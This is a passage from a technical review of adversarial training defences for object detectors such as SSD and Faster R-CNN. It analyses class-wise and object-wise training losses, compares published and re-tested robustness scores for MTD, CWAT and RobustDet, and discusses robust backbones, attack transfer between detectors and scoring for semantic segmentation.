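$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_k} = p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq y$$

The loss can grow without limit, but none of these derivatives can exceed 1 in size. For the correct class, the size is $1 - p_y$. That is 0.63 for a person box with a loss of 1, 0.86 for a dog box and almost exactly 1 for the box with a loss of 30. The very wrong box has 30 times the loss of another person box, but its gradient is only 1.6 times as large. Using $1 - p_y$ as a measure of each box's pull on the attack gives different shares:

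| Loss used in the attack | Very wrong person box | Other seven person boxes | Two dog boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 14% | 62% | 24% |
| Cap of 6 | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| Class averaging without a cap | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| Cap of 6 and class averaging | 0% | 39% | 61% |

In this example, class averaging alone raises the dogs' share of the gradient by 32 points, compared with 4 points for the cap alone. The very wrong box still makes up 21% of the final loss, but it has no influence on the next step because its gradient is zero.

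The gradient of the box-position loss also stops growing once the error is large, because SSD uses the smooth L1 loss, which increases linearly for large errors. One object's loss might go to infinity, as Chen, Kung and Chen fear, but that alone would not make the object dominate the attack.

A more serious problem is that a box the detector already mislabels influences the attack more than one it still labels correctly. By this measure, a box with a 99% probability for the correct class has a gradient of 0.01, while a mislabelled box with a 4% probability for that class has a gradient of 0.96, almost a hundred times as large. Croce and colleagues found that this effect can stop an attack from changing the remaining correct labels.

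A cap of 6 solves only part of this problem. The labelling loss reaches 6 when the probability of the correct class falls to 0.25%. Pascal VOC has 20 classes plus "background", so a box is certain to be mislabelled once that probability drops below 1/21, or 4.8%, a loss of about 3. Between 3 and 6, the attack keeps raising the loss on a box that the detector already mislabels. DAG, the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, drops a region as soon as the detector mislabels it, and later masked losses did the same for pixels.

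A pixel's effect on the loss depends on these gradients and on how strongly the pixel influences each box's scores, which varies from box to box. A sign step also moves every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient is. If a dog is far from the people, the pixels that mainly affect the dog still change by the full amount to attack it. Dominance matters where the same pixels affect several objects and the best changes for attacking each object conflict.

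Suppose raising one pixel value by one unit lowers the loss of each of the eight person boxes by 0.1 and raises the loss of each of the two dog boxes by 0.3. The plain sum changes by −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, so the attack lowers the pixel value. With class averaging, the change is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = +0.1, so the attack raises the pixel value. Class averaging changes the attack only at pixels where the weighting reverses the sign of the loss change.

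### The training algorithm

The fast version of CWAT follows free adversarial training, with $m = 4$ repetitions of each batch. Each repetition has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class-wise loss with respect to the perturbation $\delta$, on the images as currently altered.
2. Compute the gradient of the detector's ordinary loss with respect to the weights $\theta$, on the same altered images, and update the weights.
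3. Move every value of the perturbation by the full budget, in the direction given by the gradient from step 1.
4. Project the perturbation back into the budget.

Leaving out momentum, which carries part of each weight update over to the next, the steps are:

$$d = \nabla_\delta L_{\text{class}}(\theta, x+\delta)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta)$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(d)\right)$$

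Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Only the attack uses the class-wise loss $L_{\text{class}}$, and the weight update uses the ordinary loss $L$. Leaving the caps out of the update makes sense, because they would remove boxes with a loss above 6, which the detector badly needs to learn. But the update also leaves out the class weights. CWAT therefore balances the classes when deciding how to alter an image, but classes with more objects still have more influence on what the detector learns from it.

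Using two losses also departs from the min-max problem, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. The class-wise attack does not look for the image with the highest ordinary loss, so the detector does not train against the worst case for the loss it minimises. As with MTD, experiments have to show whether more evenly attacked images make up for this. Lébé and colleagues also caution that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack objective, one budget and one detection loss, which may limit how well the defence transfers to unseen attacks or other detector designs.

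With a budget of 8 and steps of the same size, a perturbation that starts at zero can change each pixel value only by −8, 0 or +8, so the detector never trains on changes in between.

Each batch also starts with the perturbation left over from the previous batch, so only the last three of its four weight updates use a perturbation adapted to its own images.

The pseudocode is ambiguous about whether each image gets its own perturbation. It averages the gradient $d$ over all images in the batch, as *Universal Adversarial Training* does, which would produce a single perturbation for the whole batch. But Chen, Kung and Chen describe a perturbation that attacks all objects in a given image, so it is more likely that each image gets its own. The difference could be large. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on shared perturbations labelled 91.8% of images correctly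 under a universal attack, but only 17.2% under a 20-step attack computed for each image.

CWAT needs two backward passes per update instead of one because the attack and the weight update use different losses. This roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training. The *Supplemental Materials* compare this with 23 passes for MTD: 10 for each of its two attacks, 2 to choose between them and 1 to update the weights. In practice, fast CWAT ran 3.19 times as fast as MTD on four graphics cards.

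That comparison uses a version of MTD with 10-step attacks. In Zhang and Wang's published algorithm, each attack takes a single step, so the same count gives 5 passes instead of 23. CWAT's speed advantage over the original MTD is therefore probably much smaller.

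## What class-aware training achieved in its own tests

Chen, Kung and Chen ran their main tests on SSD with a VGG-16 backbone, as Zhang and Wang had for MTD. They fine-tuned an SSD that was already trained instead of training from scratch as Zhang and Wang had. Their Pascal VOC training set has 16,551 images with 40,058 objects, and their COCO set has 118,287 images. They trained with a budget of 8 and tested mainly with ten-step PGD at the same budget.

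### Pascal VOC: a narrow lead for the object-wise version

These are the mAP scores on the VOC 2007 test images. "MTD" is their own fast version of the method.

| Training | Clean images | Classification attack | Box attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Labelling loss only | 46.7 | 23.6 | 33.4 | not tested |
| MTD | 46.6 | 22.1 | 35.1 | 18.2 |
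| OWAT | 51.8 | 22.9 | 37.2 | 20.3 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 19.9 |

OWAT scored slightly higher than CWAT in every test, including the class-wise attack that CWAT trains against. Chen, Kung and Chen report one score per detector and no repeated training runs, so gaps of half a point may be due to chance, as may CWAT's 0.3-point lead over MTD under the classification attack. Its 4.7-point lead on clean images is more convincing, though CWAT still scored 23.9 points lower than the standard detector on them.

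Chen, Kung and Chen call OWAT the best of the methods on VOC, but under the classification attack the old baseline of training on the labelling loss alone beat it by 0.7 points. CWAT scored 22.4 under the same attack, well below the 29.1 that Zhang and Wang published for the original MTD. Whether CWAT improved on MTD against this attack therefore depends on how faithful the re-implementation of MTD was.

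Both new methods scored about 50 under DAG, but this is weak evidence of robustness. The undefended SSD scored 29.1 under the same attack, compared with 0.3 in Zhang and Wang's tests, so this version of DAG must have been far less effective than theirs.

### COCO: a clearer lead for the class-wise version

On COCO the order changed:

| Training | Clean images | Classification attack | Box attack | Class-wise attack |
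|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| MTD, ordinary PGD training | 19.0 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| MTD, fast | 24.2 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| OWAT | 21.1 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 7.4 |
| CWAT | 23.7 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 9.2 |

Under the classification attack, CWAT beat OWAT by 4.2 points and the fast MTD by 1.2. Chen, Kung and Chen attribute the difference in results between the datasets to the number of classes per image. Most VOC images contain few objects, about 2.4 on average in the training set, and even fewer classes, while COCO scenes are more crowded and varied.

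The explanation fits the mathematics, since the class-wise and object-wise attacks are identical on an image with one class. It also fits the poor result on COCO, where OWAT fell 3 points behind the fast MTD under the classification attack. But COCO also has four times as many classes, and a standard SSD scores much lower on it. A more direct test would score the detectors separately on images with one class and images with several. Chen, Kung and Chen counted the classes in each image but did not split the scores that way.

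CWAT also lost more on COCO, where its score on clean images was just over half the standard detector's. Under the class-wise attack, it scored only about a fifth of what the standard detector scored on clean images. Fast training does not seem to be the reason, because the fast version of MTD scored higher than the slower one on clean images and under the classification attack.

### Did robustness improve evenly?

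Chen, Kung and Chen say that CWAT improves robustness "effectively and evenly" for all classes compared with earlier defences. Their per-class results for VOC, which cover three attacks, including a multi-task attack built using MTD's method, let us partly check this claim. The table below gives AP for seven of the 20 classes. The last row is the standard deviation over all 20, calculated from the published scores.

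| Class | Multi-task attack: OWAT | Multi-task attack: CWAT | Class-wise attack: OWAT | Class-wise attack: CWAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 5.4 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Dog | 8.0 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
| Potted plant | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Sheep | 14.4 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| Train | 31.5 | 25.1 | 25.9 | 24.8 |
| Person | 31.7 | 31.4 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| Car | 40.9 | 41.1 | 42.5 | 43.5 |
| Mean of all 20 | 22.5 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
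| Spread of all 20 | 11.5 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

Under the multi-task attack, CWAT's scores were a little more even across classes than OWAT's. Cows, dogs and sheep gained about 3 or 4 points each, but more classes lost than gained. Part of the narrowing came from losses among the stronger classes, including trains (down 6.4 points) and horses (down 3.3). Under the class-wise attack, the spread did not change. Cows, the weakest class, fell from 5.8 to 3.3, while cars, the strongest, rose by a point.

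AP for people changed by half a point or less under every attack, which also fits the theory poorly. If a numerous class dominates an ordinary attack, shifting the attack's weight away from people during training should make the detector less robust on people and more robust on the classes that appear beside them.

The table has no column for MTD, so it can't be used to compare CWAT with earlier defences. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector (Supplementary Material)*, by Dong, Wei and Lin, lists an MTD detector's AP for each VOC class. Under a classification attack, AP ranged from 4.0 for potted plants to 51.6 for sofas, with a mean of 31.0 and a standard deviation of 14.7, or 47% of the mean. For CWAT under the multi-task attack, the standard deviation was 46% of the mean. The two groups used different attacks and different code, so the comparison is only rough, but it gives no sign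 that CWAT's AP was more even across classes than MTD's.

For COCO, where class balancing seemed to help most, neither the paper nor the *Supplemental Materials* lists scores by class. The supplement does include example images in which the class-wise attack fools a standard SSD on every object. On VOC, the attack reduced the undefended detector to 0.6 mAP. Cars scored 9.2, which accounted for three quarters of the remaining mAP. Chen, Kung and Chen suspect that SSD's handling of large objects protects cars. A class-balanced attack also has a built-in advantage on mAP, which weights the classes equally too.

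### Which part of the method helped?

The comparison of loss caps does not settle this, because Chen, Kung and Chen varied the cap only in the task-wise version. They did not train OWAT without a cap, or CWAT with class averaging alone. Moving from the task-wise version to OWAT, both with a cap of 6, raised the clean score on VOC from 43.0 to 51.8 and the box-attack score from 33.4 to 37.2. These gains are much larger than any that class averaging added on VOC.

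The paper states that a cap of 2 protects better against box attacks and a cap of 4 against classification attacks, but its own ten-step tests conflict with this. The cap of 4 did better under the box attack, and the two caps were almost level under the classification attack.

Chen, Kung and Chen also trained an SSD with a different backbone, ResNet-50. CWAT raised its score from 7.0 to 24.4 under the classification attack and from 1.6 to 25.0 under the class-wise attack. Under a one-step box attack, the undefended detector scored slightly higher, 42.0 against 40.1. They tested no rival defence on this backbone, so the results show that CWAT works with ResNet-50 but not whether its class balancing contributes to the gains. Li and colleagues later found that the reported robustness of both MTD and CWAT was overestimated, so all of the defended detectors' scores are probably too high.

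### Robust fairness: classes that stay weak across a dataset

CWAT addresses imbalance within an image. Research on classifiers has found another kind of imbalance, in which adversarial training leaves some classes much weaker than others even when all classes have the same number of training images. CWAT's class averaging could not correct this in classifiers, because each image has only one label.

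Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, named this the robust fairness problem. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, their classifier labelled 98% of cars and 89% of cats correctly, but a PGD attack with a budget of 8 fooled it on every image in both classes. After adversarial training, it correctly labelled 93% of clean cars and 67% of attacked ones, compared with 65% of clean cats and 17% of attacked ones. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more for cats, which were already slightly harder to classify, and protected them less against the attack.

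Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show why this can happen. The two classes are bell curves on either side of zero, and the harder class is more spread out. An attacker can push every point towards the other class by the budget, so a robust classifier has to separate curves whose centres are closer together. This moves the best boundary towards the harder class.

Suppose the easy class is centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class at +3 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.78, where the classifier gets 1.3% of the easy class and 3.0% of the hard class wrong. With a perturbation budget of 1, training a robust classifier is equivalent to moving the centres to −2 and +2, which puts the boundary at −0.34. On clean data, the error rate then falls to 0.4% for the easy class and rises to 4.7% for the hard class.

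Detectors show a similar pattern. In Dong and colleagues' per-class results, a standard SSD detected cows almost as well as cars in clean images, with AP of 83.0 and 85.4. After MTD training, the scores fell to 37.9 for cows and 71.2 for cars. Cows were also the weakest class for both OWAT and CWAT under attack. VOC's unequal class sizes may explain some of this gap, but balancing the classes within each image did not close it.

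Changing class weights may not be enough, even in classifiers. Xu and colleagues gave deer up to 4.5 times the weight of other classes in the part of the loss that measures resistance to attack. Attacks then changed the labels of fewer correctly classified deer, but the model mislabelled more deer without any attack. Training the weak class with a larger perturbation budget worked better. Their full method, which adjusts both weights and budgets during training, cut the worst class's robust error from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average error from 56.4% to 52.7%.

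A later method, in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), penalises differences between classes directly:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \bar{R} + \sqrt{\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average over classes of the loss on attacked images, $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is the variance of that loss between classes, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising this objective gives more weight to the classes that currently do worst, whereas CWAT gives a class the same weight however badly the detector handles it. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, accuracy on the worst class rose from 18.8% with plain adversarial training to 32.3% with the variance penalty, while average accuracy fell only from 47.0% to 46.6%. Accuracy on the worst class is harder to improve when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, it was 1% with plain adversarial training and with three of the alternatives in the same comparison.

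Different models are weak on much the same classes. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored 17 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers based on the size of change that each can provably withstand. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four, which suggests that the images contribute more to the weakness than the training method does.

Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. This is true of the absolute gap, which has to be small when a model scores near zero on every class. Their other measure, a Gini coefficient, is relative to the model's average score. By that measure, the five models with the highest robustness scores were the five most equal across classes.

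Two other methods address problems closer to those in detection. *Class Aware Robust Training* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a different method from CWAT despite the similar name, trains classifiers with extra protection for classes chosen in advance as important, such as diseased cells in medical images. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) deals with datasets in which some classes are rare, as they are in most detection data. On a deliberately unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, its method reached 25.1% accuracy on the rare classes under AutoAttack, compared with 17.8% for an earlier method designed for such data.

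## The 2025 re-test and the robust backbone

MTD's and CWAT's published scores came mostly from researchers testing their own methods, each with their own attack code. Li and colleagues (preprint 2023, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025) retested the main robust versions of SSD under one common test. They found that MTD and CWAT were about as robust as plain adversarial training, and that RobustDet, the detector with the best published scores, had almost no robustness. Starting from a backbone that was already robust helped far more than any of these methods.

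### RobustDet: different weights for clean and attacked images

Dong and colleagues designed RobustDet, which the re-test calls AARD, to avoid the conflict they had found between learning from clean and adversarial images. An ordinary detector uses the same weights for both. RobustDet keeps several sets of weights for each convolution, the filtering operation that accounts for most of a backbone's computation, and mixes them differently for each image.

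A separate network, the discriminator, processes the image first and outputs $M$ probabilities, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_M$. These determine the mix:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, \theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th version of the weights. Suppose one weight has two versions, 0.2 and 0.6. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for a clean image, the detector uses a weight of 0.24. If it outputs 0.1 and 0.9 for an attacked image, the detector uses 0.56.

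An attacker can target the discriminator too, so Dong and colleagues gave it a training loss of its own:

$$L_{\text{disc}} = \max\left(0,\; \text{JS}(D(a), D(s)) - \text{JS}(D(a), D(o)) + 0.6\right)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's output and $a$ is any training image. The image $s$ is of the same type as $a$ (both clean or both attacked), and $o$ is of the opposite type. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The loss is zero only when the output for $a$ is at least 0.6 closer to the output for $s$ than to the output for $o$. With natural logarithms the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so the discriminator must separate clean and attacked images almost completely to reach this margin. Without this loss, RobustDet's score under the classification attack was 4.2 points lower.

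A second version of RobustDet adds a reconstruction module partway through the backbone. During training, the module has to rebuild the clean image from the backbone's features, even when the input is an attacked image. This should make the features of the two images more alike. Dong and colleagues reported these mAP scores on Pascal VOC at a budget of 8:

| Detector | Clean images | Classification attack | Box attack | Class-wise attack |
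|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| RobustDet with reconstruction | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 48.0 |

On COCO, RobustDet scored 36.7 on clean images and 20.6 under the classification attack. Reconstruction slightly lowered both scores, which Dong and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's limited capacity for so many classes.

These results would have been a large advance. RobustDet lost only 2.1 points on clean VOC images, while MTD and CWAT had each lost more than 20. Under the classification attack, RobustDet scored almost twice as high as CWAT.

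The comparison with those methods had problems even before the re-test. Dong and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, and their row for MTD combines scores from two different detectors. The 29.1 under the classification attack comes from Zhang and Wang's original, and the 18.2 under the class-wise attack comes from Chen, Kung and Chen's weaker re-implementation.

The networks also differed. Dong and colleagues removed batch normalisation from RobustDet's backbone because earlier research had found that it makes networks easier to attack, while the original MTD kept it. Lébé and colleagues later trained MTD both ways. Without batch normalisation, its clean score rose from 46.6 to 64.1 and its score under a classification attack from 7.5 to 16.8. They may have changed the optimiser at the same time, and they limited the ℓ2 norm of the attack, so the figures don't apply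 directly to the original comparison. But a large part of RobustDet's lead on clean images may have come from removing batch normalisation.

### Why smaller steps make a stronger attack

Li and colleagues kept the perturbation budget at 8 and reduced the PGD step size to 2. The attacker could make the same changes as before but was better at finding the most harmful ones.

An invented loss for a single pixel value shows why. Let $\delta$ be the change to that value, between −8 and 8, and let the loss be $25 - (\delta - 5)^2$. The most harmful change is 5, where the loss is 25. PGD starts at zero and moves one full step at a time towards higher loss:

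| Steps taken | Step size 8: change | Loss | Step size 2: change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24 |

With steps of 8, the attack jumps over the peak and back again, so after any even number of steps, whether 20 or 200, the pixel is unchanged. With steps of 2, the attack stays within one unit of the peak.

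A large step in a real image also changes hundreds of thousands of pixel values at once, although the gradient for each value measures the effect of changing that value alone.

Very small steps, by contrast, can leave most of the budget unused, since twenty steps of 0.1 move a pixel value by at most 2. Lébé and colleagues chose the number of steps in their own tests (40 for PGD) so that the attack would reach its budget on every model.

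Dong and colleagues had checked whether more steps would break RobustDet. They tried FGSM and then PGD with 5, 10 and 20 steps, and RobustDet remained robust throughout. The test is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the steps are too large.

An attack's success against an undefended detector is also poor evidence that it is strong enough to test a defended one, because even a badly tuned attack can succeed there. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the classification attack reduced the standard SSD's score from 77.5 to 1.8.

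Defences that train with full-budget steps, such as the original MTD and the fast version of CWAT, carry a further risk. A test attack with the same step size produces much the same kind of perturbation as the training attack, so the detector may have learned to resist those perturbations but not others within the same budget.

### What the re-test found

Here are the published and re-tested scores of SSD on Pascal VOC under the classification attack:

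| Training | Published mAP | Re-tested mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 18.3 | 20.7 |
| MTD | 29.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 22.4 | 21.0 |
| RobustDet | 41.5 | 0.7 |

A faulty reimplementation is unlikely to explain RobustDet's drop, because Li and colleagues attacked Dong and colleagues' official code. In the re-test, RobustDet scored even lower than a standard SSD, which scored 1.3.

The discriminator is a likely weak point. An attacker who knows the whole network can compute gradients through the discriminator as well as the detector. If the attacker makes the discriminator respond to an altered image much as it would to a clean one, RobustDet uses weights suited to clean images, which are probably about as fragile as an ordinary SSD's. The discriminator may also have learned to recognise the traces of one particular attack. Small steps leave different traces from large ones,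 so changing the step size alone could make attacked images harder to recognise.

The results for MTD and CWAT are less dramatic. CWAT's score fell by only 1.4 points, but it ended just 0.3 points ahead of plain adversarial training. MTD ended 1.1 points behind, whereas Zhang and Wang had reported a lead of 10.8 points. Most of this change comes from MTD's lower score, but 2.4 points come from a better result for plain adversarial training, which suggests that the 2019 baseline was undertrained or poorly tuned.

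Differences in code could also have affected the results for MTD and CWAT. Dong and colleagues state on their code page that neither method came with source code, and they provide reproductions of both. Anyone who re-tests these methods therefore has to rebuild the training as well as the attack, so the re-test can't separate the effect of smaller steps from that of a different implementation. Comparisons between methods within the re-test are more reliable than comparisons with published scores.

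### Starting from a robust backbone

A backbone trained normally on ImageNet is fragile, so adversarial training has to make it robust while the rest of the detector learns to find objects. Li and colleagues instead started with a backbone that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector on adversarial examples, but updated the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate.

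The lower learning rate matters because fine-tuning can overwrite what the backbone has learned. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, 77 times as many as the 16,551 in the VOC training set, so a backbone can learn robust features from ImageNet that would be hard to relearn from VOC.

The recipe leaves the detector's structure unchanged. These are the VOC scores under the classification attack:

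| Detector and training | Ordinary backbone | Robust backbone |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, plain adversarial training | 20.7 | 25.2 |
| SSD, CWAT | 21.0 | 27.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, plain adversarial training | 19.0 | 32.2 |

Faster R-CNN gained 13.2 points, more than was reported for any version of MTD or CWAT over plain adversarial training. It also moved from slightly behind SSD to well ahead of it, so comparing the two designs on ordinary backbones would have been misleading about how robust each can become.

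On SSD, CWAT kept a small advantage over plain adversarial training, of 2.5 points with the robust backbone and 0.3 points without it. On Faster R-CNN, both methods scored 32.2. It is unclear why class balancing should help one detector and not the other. Testing on VOC may also have hidden a benefit, since CWAT's clearer gains had come on COCO.

Other work supports the idea. *FROD* (2023) also aimed to build robust detectors from robust classifiers, using RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, and compared the results with MTD and CWAT on VOC. Researchers have also found robust backbones useful for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel. Lébé and colleagues found that changing only SSD's labelling loss made the detector less sensitive to small changes and also protected it against box attacks. They suggest, citing Li and colleagues, that the new loss altered the features in the shared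 backbone.

The main practical obstacle is finding a suitable backbone. Robust versions of common networks such as ResNet-50 can be downloaded, but the YOLO detectors use custom backbones. *PBCAT* (2025), from the same group as the re-test, states that adversarially training a detector successfully requires a robust backbone, and that none is available for current YOLO models. Someone would first have to train one on ImageNet, which would take considerable compute.

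With a robust ResNet-50 already available, the remaining training is manageable. *PBCAT* reports that Li and colleagues' method takes 34 hours to train on COCO for Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS and 32 for DN-DETR. *PBCAT*'s own method, which also trains against adversarial patches, takes 38 to 48 hours.

### Do some types of detector resist attacks better?

These three detectors have quite different designs. Faster R-CNN has two stages, while FCOS has one and predicts boxes directly from positions in its feature maps, without SSD's default boxes. DN-DETR is a detection transformer, so it processes the backbone's features with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and returns a set of boxes without default boxes or non-maximum suppression.

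Li and colleagues applied their recipe to these newer designs on COCO and concluded that a detector's robustness depends more on its backbone than on the parts specific to detection, such as those that propose or predict boxes.

Without adversarial training, the choice of detector makes little difference to robustness. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) attacked six detectors on 1,000 driving images from the BDD100K dataset, using 40 steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 16. Each detector combined Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet with one of four backbones, two convolutional networks and two transformers. The detectors scored between 28.7 and 31.8 on clean images and between 0.01 and 1.5 under attack. The budget mattered much more than the detector. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone fell from 30.2 on clean images to 25.4 at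 a budget of 2, 18.7 at 4 and 4.2 at 8.

Detection transformers are vulnerable too. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked four versions of DETR, the original detection transformer, on COCO and KITTI. They used FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a wrong label. They found DETR about as vulnerable as convolutional detectors, even though these old attacks were designed for classifiers and targeted only DETR's labels. The attacks also changed the network's attention maps, which show how strongly each part of an image influences the features of the others.

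Nazeri and colleagues also built an attack specifically for DETR, whose transformer refines its predictions over several layers and is trained with a loss at each one. The attack starts with a small one-step change to the image, then raises the labelling and box-position losses at the intermediate layers and the output, while keeping the total change small. On COCO, it worked better than the older attacks, and its changes were less visible.

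Their PGD formula uses the same symbol for the step size and the size of the FGSM change. If the steps were that large, the lesson of the re-test applies here too. This would hardly affect their conclusion, because the undefended models failed anyway, but the same attack would be a poor test of a robust DETR.

*A comparative analysis of CNN and vision transformer* (2026) compared RT-DETR, a fast detection transformer, with a convolutional detector under adversarial interference. RT-DETR detected objects slightly more accurately overall, but the convolutional detector was less likely to mislabel them. Neither this comparison nor Nazeri and colleagues' study gives a reason to expect robustness from the transformer design alone.

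### Small objects

Small objects remained a weakness in Li and colleagues' COCO results even with a robust backbone. Ordinary detectors also have trouble with small objects, so it is useful to ask how much of this weakness the attack causes.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit provide figures that help answer this. They replaced the convolutions of a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN with RobustDet's switching ones and attacked it at a budget of 16. The scores below are split by object size, and the last row is calculated from the two above it:

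| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector, clean images | 12.4 | 34.6 | 54.4 |
| RobustDet version, clean images | 8.1 | 22.4 | 36.7 |
| RobustDet version, attacked images | 2.4 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Share of clean score kept under attack | 30% | 33% | 32% |

Under attack, the detector scored about five times as high on large objects as on small ones, but it kept nearly the same share of its clean score at every size. Compared with the standard detector, the defence also lowered the score on clean images by about a third at every size. In this test, scores on small objects were low under attack mainly because the detector was already bad at finding them.

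This pattern comes from only one detector with a weak defence, and other robust detectors may behave differently. If it is general, better detection of small objects on clean images should also help under attack, as Zhang and Wang expected in 2019. Small objects matter for driving because a distant pedestrian or traffic light occupies very few pixels.

### Attacks transfer between detectors with similar backbones

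Nazeri and colleagues use a transfer rate to measure how well an attack computed on one detector works against another. For an attack computed on detector $n$ and used against detector $m$, it is:

$$\text{TR}_{m,n} = \frac{\text{score lost by } m}{\text{score lost by } n}$$

A rate of 1 means that the attack does as much damage to the new target as to the detector it was made for. The table applies this formula to Chen, Monteuuis and Petit's scores for the standard Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, which scored 30.2 on clean images:

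| Attack computed on | Backbone | Target's score under attack | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-101 | 3.6 | 0.91 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 5.7 | 0.81 |
| RetinaNet | PVT (transformer) | 11.8 | 0.62 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | 18.4 | 0.39 |

An attack computed on the target itself left it with a score of 0.18. The attack from RetinaNet, a different type of detector with the same backbone, was almost as harmful. The attack from another Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone left the target with more than half of its accuracy. Attacks computed using ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, fell in between.

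Attacks also transferred between tasks. The attack computed on the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN reduced the score of a model that uses the same backbone to outline individual objects from 19.8 to 1.5. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit therefore suggest that a vehicle might be safer with a different backbone for each task than with a shared one.

Nazeri and colleagues' results complicate this account. Attacks transferred well among their four versions of DETR but poorly from DETR to Faster R-CNN. All four use a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbone, as Faster R-CNN often does. If their Faster R-CNN had one of these, a similar backbone was not enough for the attack to transfer. An attack aimed only at DETR's labels may depend more on the transformer layers than an attack that raises the whole detection loss.

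These results are all for undefended detectors, but they raise a possible concern about Li and colleagues' recipe, because many robust detectors may start from the same few public backbones. An attacker could guess the backbone, train their own detector on it and use that detector to compute attacks. Fine-tuning changes the backbone only slowly, so these attacks might transfer well. However, a robust detector should limit the damage from any attack within its perturbation budget.

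### RobustDet's original scores in later papers

Researchers still cite the original RobustDet scores. Three years after the preprint of the re-test, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit repeat in an appendix that RobustDet scores higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images. Lébé and colleagues list RobustDet among existing defences and cite the re-test only for its finding about backbones.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit's own experiment is consistent with the re-test. Their RobustDet version of Faster R-CNN scored 19.8 on clean images, compared with 30.2 for the standard detector, a larger loss than the small one Dong and colleagues had reported for SSD. Under attack it scored 6.2, compared with 0.18 for the standard detector. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit take this as evidence that the technique improves robustness, and they think better training settings could raise both scores. They don't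 state the attack's step size, and a stronger attack might lower the 6.2.

They then compare RobustDet with their own defence, which flags an image as attacked when an object detector and a segmentation model disagree about it. They report a detection rate of 99.9% for their method and 19% for RobustDet, but the two rates measure different things. The first is the share of attacked images that their method flags, and the second is the share on which RobustDet's output still roughly matches the correct answer. After flagging an attack, a system still needs another way to find any pedestrians in the image.

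Part of the problem is that object detection has no equivalent of RobustBench, which tests new and old classifiers against the same attacks. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) argue that defences for detectors have progressed more slowly than those for classifiers because evaluation isn't standardised. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests many COCO detectors under the same attacks and groups the results by backbone and detector type. However, it found only two trained detectors to include for Pascal VOC, the dataset used to support most of the claims about MTD, CWAT and RobustDet.

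## Semantic segmentation: adversarial training for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road", "person" or "background", to every pixel in an image. It doesn't separate individual objects, so two people standing side by side form one region. Much as with detectors, early defences for segmentation models failed under stronger attacks, and training from a robust backbone then worked better.

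### Two ways to score a segmentation

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the model labels correctly. For each class, IoU is the overlap between the pixels the model assigns to the class and the pixels that belong to it, divided by their combined area. Both areas are usually counted over the whole test set. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of these values over the classes.

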